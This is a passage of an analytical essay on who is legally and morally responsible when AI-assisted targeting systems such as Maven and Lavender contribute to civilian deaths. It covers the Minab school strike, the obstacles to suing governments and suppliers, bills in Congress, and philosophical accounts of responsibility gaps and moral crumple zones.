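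The reported facts support at least a breach of the duty to verify. The United States had time to check the target, because it was a fixed building and the United States chose when the war would begin. A recent photograph would have shown a school. The approver might have a defence if they had no reason to doubt an official record, but that defence would not help the state, because the Defense Intelligence Agency is also part of the United States.

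The finding of recklessness needs more evidence because it depends on what particular people knew. The CNN report would support that finding if the warnings concerned this site and reached somebody who could have stopped the strike.

The US inquiry has been slow. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged Washington in March to conclude it (AFP, 2026). Investigators planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. They sent their findings to Central Command in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the command needed to examine failures that went back years. In early July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. The Pentagon had still published nothing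 by 26 November, according to O'Connor's article on the Iran war.

### Records an investigator would need

To find out what went wrong in Minab, an investigator would have to separate three kinds of failure. In a data error, the record of the site was false or out of date. In a software error, the program changed or misread a correct record, or hid something important in it. In a failure to check, someone had the means to notice the problem but did not use them. The following records would help.

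| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Full history of the site's entry in the target database | Who listed it, from what sources, and when anyone last reviewed it |
| Alerts and the responses to them | Which warnings appeared, who saw them and why they went ahead |
| Saved versions of the software and models, with inputs and outputs | Whether Maven proposed the site or only displayed it, and whether it kept the date of the record |
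| Lists of protected sites and searches of them | Whether the school was listed and whether anyone looked |
| The approver's screen and access log | What the approver saw, opened and had time to read |
| Staff rosters and orders about pace | Whether anyone could have done the required checks |
| The missiles' programmed coordinates, any images they sent back and the damage reports | Whether they hit the intended point, and when headquarters learned about the children |

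The database's history matters because reports differ on how the record described the school. Most say it was listed as a naval base, but two people told the Washington Post that intelligence had labelled it a factory or an arms depot. An old map would explain the naval base label, but a factory or arms depot label would suggest that a person or program had made a new mistake.

Investigators should not assume that Claude was the only language model in use. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven. Just Security reports that the declaration linked these workflows to strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

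If the Pentagon kept the software as it was that morning, engineers could run it again with a corrected record. If it no longer recommended the school as a target, bad data would be the likely cause; otherwise, they would look for a fault in the program. They could also give analysts an hour to study the original screen. If most of them noticed the problem, the original staff had probably been careless or rushed, and the rosters would help to show which.

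An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, so the time of the damage reports could reveal a further breach. A second round of strikes hit the area about three hours after the first. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, argued that US forces had an opportunity to reassess the target after the first news reports.

### Claims against governments and suppliers

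Even with those records, the families in Minab would have trouble finding a court to hear their case. The United States cannot be sued in its own courts without its consent. The main law that gives consent, the Federal Tort Claims Act, excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from wartime combat. Judges may also refuse to review a choice of target. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim over a Sudanese medicine factory that US cruise missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners said the intelligence was wrong, but the court treated the matter as a political question.

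An Iranian court could award the families damages, but they would struggle to collect, and international law generally protects a state's armed forces from suits in another state's courts. Families in Gaza face similar barriers in Israel, where the law excludes claims for combat action and a 2012 amendment restricts claims from enemy territory.

Iran could bring a claim on the families' behalf. It took the airliner case to the International Court of Justice in 1989, which led to the 1996 settlement. That case relied partly on aviation treaties, which do not cover an attack on a school. The United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and in 2018 it announced it was ending a treaty of friendship with Iran that had allowed other cases.

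A law passed in 2019 lets the Pentagon make voluntary payments to civilians. A commander must first find that the recipient is friendly to the United States, which could exclude some bereaved parents in Minab.

People who sued the supplier instead would avoid some of these obstacles but face others. Relatives of the airliner's passengers also sued the companies that built Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed that claim too, holding that the protection against claims over combat also covered the suppliers. The case is quite close to a claim against Palantir, because Aegis informed a crew who made the final decision. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, especially when a contractor has broken the military's instructions.

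A contractor has another defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defence may fit machine learning badly, because the Pentagon can specify how often a model must recognise a truck, but nobody specifies everything the model learns from its training data.

Calling Maven a weapon would probably not help the families, because the protection depends on the combat, not the type of equipment. Calling it a product could help more, because in many US states the victim of a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The European Union's new product liability law expressly treats software as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The families would still have to show a defect, and a program that correctly displays a false record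 may not have one unless a court accepts that it should have shown the record's age more clearly. If the platform did warn its users, the supplier has a good answer to that argument.

If Maven is a service, the families would usually have to prove that the company was careless and that it owed a duty to people it had no dealings with. It would be easier to accuse a supplier of carelessness if its engineers adjusted the software during the war. But the more closely those engineers worked with the troops, the stronger their claim to the protection for combat. Under any of the labels, the government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the logs out of court.

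### Questions from Congress

Since the courts offer so little, the families' best chance of an explanation may be the US Congress. On 12 March House Democrats led by Sara Jacobs wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Their letter, quoted by Common Dreams, also asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" The families would learn little from a yes or no without knowing what the person had looked at. Five days later, 46 senators sent their own letter, which asked about lists of protected sites, among other things.

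In July, 25 senators asked the Pentagon to release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike and explain how it would prevent another (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In November, Thomas Massie, a Republican member of the House, cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Hegseth that blamed changes to the Pentagon's systems for protecting civilians. The Pentagon's inspector general had already found that the department had started shutting down its programme to reduce civilian harm, although the law required it to keep one (Army Times, 2026, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*).

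Congress knows little about the wider use of these systems. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that senior members lacked basic information about AI in the strikes on Iran. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was nevertheless confident that a human was in the loop. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, has taken evidence on military AI and human rights from groups including Amnesty International. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn urged members in *Questions for Congress* (2026) to ask defence officials how they use AI for targeting and what protects civilians from its mistakes.

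The House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill covers AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which would bring Maven under the directive even if it isn't classed as a weapon. The Senate version would require operators to train in questioning and overriding AI, and would create a repository of failure reports. In July, Just Security expected the two chambers to vote on a compromise in December or January.

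Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audits of high-consequence uses of AI. Senator Adam Schiff's would require an accountable commander for each engagement "or class of engagements". The last phrase could let one officer answer for thousands of strikes he never examined. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow exceptions to its limits on autonomous weapons only for weapons that make no more errors than trained people. That test requires a comparison that Bo doubts anyone can make.

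Just Security found that these bills give little guidance on what information to keep so that an investigator can reconstruct a decision made with AI. None of the Senate bills it examined would require a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian deaths.

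## Who is morally responsible

Even if a court acquitted everyone involved in Karim's death, his family could still be right to blame one of them. But moral blame has its own conditions, and targeting software can make them harder to meet.

### The conditions for blame

Philosophers usually blame someone for a harm only if the person had control over what happened, knew the relevant facts, and had a fair chance to act otherwise. Devitt (2022), a philosopher and cognitive scientist who studies teams of soldiers and AI, adds that the person's conduct must have been at fault and a significant cause of the harm. Recklessness and negligence both count as fault, so the officer who honestly believed the software was right about Karim could be acquitted at the ICC and still deserve blame for never considering that it could make mistakes.

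On Devitt's account, being badly informed excuses people unless they kept themselves from learning the facts. Suppose one officer has ten names to check in a day but spends only 20 seconds on Karim's file. Another officer also spends 20 seconds on it, but he has 1,000 names to check, cannot open the intelligence behind them and expects his superiors to replace him if he slows down. The officer with ten names is much more to blame, although both approve the same strike.

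As Simpson points out in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, being responsible for a death is also different from being to blame for it. A general who did nothing wrong may still owe a family an explanation when a strike his staff planned carefully kills the wrong man.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a wrong seems to call for someone to blame, but nobody meets the conditions for blame. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). The paper starts from the usual rule for machines, under which an operator who follows the manual is responsible for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual did not specify.

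A machine that learns during use does not fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The building's owner did not tell the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

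In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, with no malfunction and no confusion in its orders.

1. A way of fighting is just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, if they disclosed the machine's limits or could not have predicted what it would learn to do.
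3. The commander cannot, because he did not control the machine's choice of target.
4. The machine cannot, because it does not suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Using such machines in war is therefore unethical.

Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame. His first premise concerns weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

The premise about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow compares his machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be responsible. Yet most people blame a warlord for killings by children he armed. Although he did not control each shot, he chose to give guns to children who could not be trusted with them. A commander who launches an unpredictable machine has made a similar choice.

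Sparrow thought that having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for some time, though he expected armies to drop this step because it was slow. He also saw that a version of the problem remains when people rely on AI for the information they use to decide. His example was a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friends or enemies. He asked whether we can still blame the pilot if the display is wrong.

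His own argument does not apply to Lavender, because it concerns machines that act on their own goals. He assigns responsibility for less independent weapons as he would for artillery, where whoever orders the firing accepts the risk that a shell lands in the wrong place. Matthias's argument applies more easily, since it requires only that nobody could predict the output. But an army that cannot predict a particular output may still know roughly how often the outputs will be wrong. Even if nobody knew that the software would mark Karim, the army knew that it would mark people like him if it knew that one marking in ten was wrong. Whoever then decided to act on the list without proper checks can be blamed for that decision.

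Matthias briefly considers having a human expert verify the results of a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects the idea because hospitals would use the program where they had no expert, and if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. Armies similarly buy targeting software because they have too few analysts. The comparison is not exact, since checking a name the software has proposed may take much less time than finding it. But if an army cuts back on checking to save more time, it reopens the responsibility gap that human approval was supposed to close.

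Simpson argues that software that only recommends actions can produce blame gaps too. He starts from a 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, but the move helped AlphaGo win. Military software might likewise recommend sending a tank into a town where any commander would send infantry. The commander cannot judge such a plan by the usual principles and can rely only on the system's general record, which other people have tested and certified.

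Simpson thinks that someone who uses the system as instructed is not to blame if the plan fails and deserves no praise if it works. Responsibility moves to the people and institutions that authorised the system, though they may also be blameless if the expected benefits justified the risk. Simpson adds that autonomous weapons must expose civilians to less risk than an army without them would, and to as little as the technology allows. A similar condition seems right for targeting software.

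His argument applies better to systems that propose plans than to systems that name targets. A commander may be unable to tell a brilliant manoeuvre from a foolish one, but an officer can find out whether Karim drives a fire engine. It is also easier to measure how good a Go program is than how good a targeting system is, because every game of Go ends with a winner, while an army may never learn whether a man it killed was a fighter. The targeting system's record, on which everyone relies, could therefore be much less accurate than it looks.

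### Blaming the person who approved

Some writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a military system and for what follows. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not to the technology. In Karim's case, an officer could have said no, so there is somebody to blame.

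Both works are more convincing about institutions and the people who deploy a system than about the officer who approves a name. Devitt gives the best reason for caution about blaming that officer. People usually explain wrongful killings by "bad apples", who kill civilians on purpose, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to decide. She adds "cooked apples", good personnel whom an army has put in conditions where they cannot decide well. The officer with 1,000 names is one of them. He had the authority to refuse Karim's name, but he did not know the facts that would have given him a reason to.

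Devitt's main example is the crash of a self-driving Uber in Arizona, which Bo also cites. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and disabled the car's original safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who had been on her phone.

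The driver is not clearly innocent, because she could have watched the road. But research on radar operators since the Second World War has shown that people who monitor a mostly reliable system stop paying attention. Uber should have expected this and kept the second person in the car. Both can deserve blame, and the driver's fault does not reduce the company's.

Besides approving or rejecting each name, an officer in bad conditions can report them. Devitt thinks military personnel should watch for such conditions and do so. If the officer realises on his first morning that he cannot check 1,000 names, and carries on for a month without objecting, he shares the blame for the practice even if he could not have spotted the mistake about Karim. How much blame he shares depends on what would have happened to him if he had objected, since the risk of a bad performance review is a much weaker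 excuse than the risk of prison.

Limiting the approver's freedom is sometimes better than expanding it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in which software that blocks unsafe options can prevent harm but may also weaken the overseer's moral responsibility, which was the reason for having an overseer. If a program excluded every building whose file was out of date, the officer would be responsible for fewer decisions. That would be a good trade if it kept a school off the target list, because the purpose of making people responsible is largely to prevent the deaths that an attack on a school would cause.

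### The moral crumple zone

The opposite worry is that the approver will take the blame for a failure he could not have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct gauge of the relevant water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Newspapers mostly blamed human error.

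The way people certify a system can make this outcome likely. Elish notes that regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it hands control back to the pilots with the required warning. If the pilots then crash, the autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilots can have failed. An army could reason the same way about Lavender. If the software counts as working whenever it scores people as designed, the only failure in Karim's case is that the officer didn't notice the score was wrong.

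However, Elish studied how the press and the public assign blame, not who deserves it. An officer can receive far too much blame and still deserve some. Her argument also assumes that other people had more control, so it describes misplaced blame rather than a true responsibility gap, in which no one would be to blame.

Moral crumple zones do not form after every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the facts came out slowly, after investigators had already found the software error. Moral crumple zones are more likely when the public wants an explanation immediately.

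Military cases do not all fit her pattern either. After a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, the military disciplined twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, according to an account Devitt quotes. Those disciplined included the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground, but also a general. Devitt treats the case as a moral crumple zone because nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack, and Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, never learned who was ultimately responsible. In Gaza, the officers who approved Lavender's names are anonymous and the public has not so far singled them out, while the ICC's warrants name a prime minister and a former defence minister.

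Officers may still blame themselves. Devitt warns of moral injury, the lasting distress of people who believe they have taken part in something wrong. She thinks an army should want its officers to feel responsible for their own decisions but not guilty for the whole system. She suggests that AI could limit how much disturbing footage each officer has to watch. This might protect the officers, but an army would have to be careful that hiding the results of killing didn't make it easier to kill.

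### Many hands

Blame can also spread across so many people that no one's share seems to match the wrong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified this problem of many hands in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability for computers.

Part of the problem is finding out who did what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this gets harder as systems become more complex. Good records would help, but they might not be enough. Suppose complete records of Karim's case show that a developer carelessly labelled some civil defence workers as fighters, a commander chose a low threshold, a planner assigned too few analysts, and an officer approved the name after 20 seconds. Each of them was somewhat careless, but none of their faults seems as serious as killing a fireman at home.

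The best reply is that one person's blame does not shrink because others are also to blame. If three men push a car off a cliff, knowing that someone is inside, each is fully to blame for the death, and a fourth helper would not reduce anyone's guilt. The people in Karim's case knew less about what the others were doing, which counts in their favour, but it was somebody's job to know. A commander who receives the error rate, the staffing plan and the reports of dead firemen can see how the separate faults combine. If he changes nothing, he is much more to blame than the developer, who saw only the training data.

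Devitt would also blame the organisation. She draws on Neta Crawford, who distinguishes accidents from "systemic" civilian deaths that result from an army's rules, procedures and training. Armies often mistake systemic deaths for accidents and attribute them to individual faults. Crawford argues that military organisations are moral agents. Critics reply that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame, and Devitt adopts Crawford's view as a premise without trying to settle the dispute. Even someone who rejects Crawford's view can blame the leaders who could have changed the rules but did not.

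An army could prevent some of this confusion by deciding beforehand who will answer for what. *Meaningful Human Command*, also by Devitt, proposes this for autonomous weapons. Commanders and experts would study a system's behaviour in simulations, slowed down if necessary, and then record which actions they authorise it to take. This record is modelled on the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. For a system like Lavender, a general could sign a directive that sets the threshold, the highest acceptable error rate and the minimum checking for each name.

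Sparrow would object that this makes the general answer for deaths he could not control. It would be unfair to blame him for every mistake made under a careful directive, but he does control the directive. If it allows 20-second checks when he knows that one name in ten is wrong, it is fair to blame him for the result.

### The same list from three sources

We can see more easily what the software changes if everything else stays the same. Suppose an officer receives a list of 1,000 suspected fighters, including Karim. The officer knows that 100 of them are civilians and approves each name after 20 seconds. In one version, the list comes from an informant inside the armed group. In another, a staff of analysts wrote it, and in a third, software produced it.

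| Point | Informant | Analysts | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians on the list | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Can it explain a name? | He can, but he may lie | They can, but may misremember their reasons | Only if its designers made it show its evidence |
| How can the army test the source? | Compare some names with other evidence | Give the analysts old cases with known answers | Run thousands of known cases and change one detail at a time |
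| Who else may deserve blame? | The informant, if he lied or guessed | Careless analysts and their supervisors | Those who trained, tested and authorised it |

In each version, Karim is in the same danger and the officer is equally at fault. The officer knew that 100 civilians were on the list and made no serious attempt to identify them. Relying on software excuses him no more than relying on an informant would, because the known error rate gave him the same reason to check.

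Karim's family could also blame an informant who added his name to escape a debt, since the informant in effect used the army to murder him. Software has no such motives, which is an advantage. But if it lists Karim because of an error its developers could not have prevented, there may be nobody to blame for putting him on the list.

Another difference, according to the article in Responsible Statecraft, is that an algorithm "cannot be cross-examined". An officer can ask an analyst why she suspected Karim, and she may realise as she answers that her reasons are poor. But engineers can remove Karim's change of phone from a copy of his record and see whether his score falls. Nobody can run the same test on an informant to find out what he would have said if he had not owed Karim money.

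Software also tends to repeat the same mistake, which affects how much blame the army deserves. If most of the 100 civilians on the software's list are firemen, the army can find those firemen by checking one occupation. Leaving them on the list is then worse, because the army could have saved many people with little effort.

The thought experiment leaves out the largest practical difference, the number of names. No informant knows 37,000 fighters. If 50 analysts each needed a day to propose one name, they would take more than two years to write a list that long, which would give other officers time to check their work. The moral objection to software is therefore mostly to using all the names it can supply without adding enough people to check them.

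### When every name is correct

Even if all 1,000 people on the list were fighters, some critics would still object to killing them in this way. Drinkall lists human dignity among the continuing disputes about AI decision-support systems. Sparrow gives perhaps the clearest basis for the objection, although he was writing about autonomous weapons. He thinks that respect for an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that otherwise we treat him "like vermin". He also thinks the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why he died.

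Applied to target lists, the argument would be that an army owes each person it kills a judgement about that particular person. If officers approve names by score, nobody makes that judgement, so the officers would wrong even the fighters they kill.

Ordinary warfare is a serious problem for this argument. Gunners who shell an enemy trench kill the soldiers in it because they belong to the opposing army, without making any judgement about them as individuals. Few people think this wrongs the soldiers in a way that aiming at each of them would not. If soldiers may kill strangers in a trench, it is hard to see why they must consider the life of a fighter on a list before killing him.

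A defender could answer that the trench and the uniforms show who these people are. A man asleep at home looks like any other civilian, so only the attacker's judgement about him makes him a target. If nobody made that judgement properly, the attacker gambled with his life, and it was luck that he turned out to be a fighter. A guilty defendant could make the same complaint if the judge had convicted him by tossing a coin.

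This shows that the attacker behaved badly, but it is less clear that the fighter has a complaint. Unlike a defendant, who has a right to a fair trial, a fighter has no right to a hearing before the enemy attacks him, because an attack is not a punishment. The strongest complaint belongs to the civilians whom the same careless method could have put on the list.

The objection also applies to lists that people write by hand. Sparrow's demand does not rule out lists, since an army could meet it by having a named officer study each case, write down the reasons and answer for the death. Sparrow condemns killing for which nobody answers, and a list makes such killing easier because one signature can cover many people.

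### How each label can shift the blame

Calling the software a decision aid draws attention to the last human who acted. Simpson imagines a ship's operator who must hold down a button while the ship's guns engage 1,000 drones in five seconds. She approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them. He points out that a military might find this useful because it could hold her liable for mistakes and avoid institutional responsibility. He calls this exploitative. Suppliers can benefit in the same way. In its marketing for a military AI platform, Palantir promises a secure record of what operators and AI do. Devitt found that the marketing ultimately places responsibility on users without clearly explaining how they could verify the output of the platform's language model.

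Calling the software a decision aid can implicate senior people as easily as it can protect them. If the software only helps, then people made all the important choices, including how low to set the threshold and how many analysts to employ. A general who insists that Lavender is merely a tool cannot also blame Lavender. That label protects senior people only if inquiries stop at the officer who approved the strike.

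Calling the software the decision-maker encourages people to blame it. Devitt cites research suggesting that people feel less responsible when they work with humanlike robots, and use AI as a scapegoat when things go badly. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* warns against using a machine's outputs as "moral insulation", with layers of calculations and confidence scores between the decision-maker and the harm. After Karim's death, the army could announce that the algorithm had failed, retrain it and discipline nobody. The officer could also blame the algorithm, and he would be partly right if he had no time and no access to the file. But whoever chose to run the attacks that way would not have that excuse.

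Of the three labels, "weapon" should excuse people least, since nobody thinks a gunner is innocent because the shell did the killing. Calling the software a weapon shifts attention from the person who approved the attack to whoever decided to use the software, and to the manufacturer if it was defective. But an army could then call every wrongful death a malfunction. If testers found that the software was wrong about one person in ten and the army used it anyway, wrongly marking Karim as a target was not a malfunction, because the software was performing as well as the army had expected.
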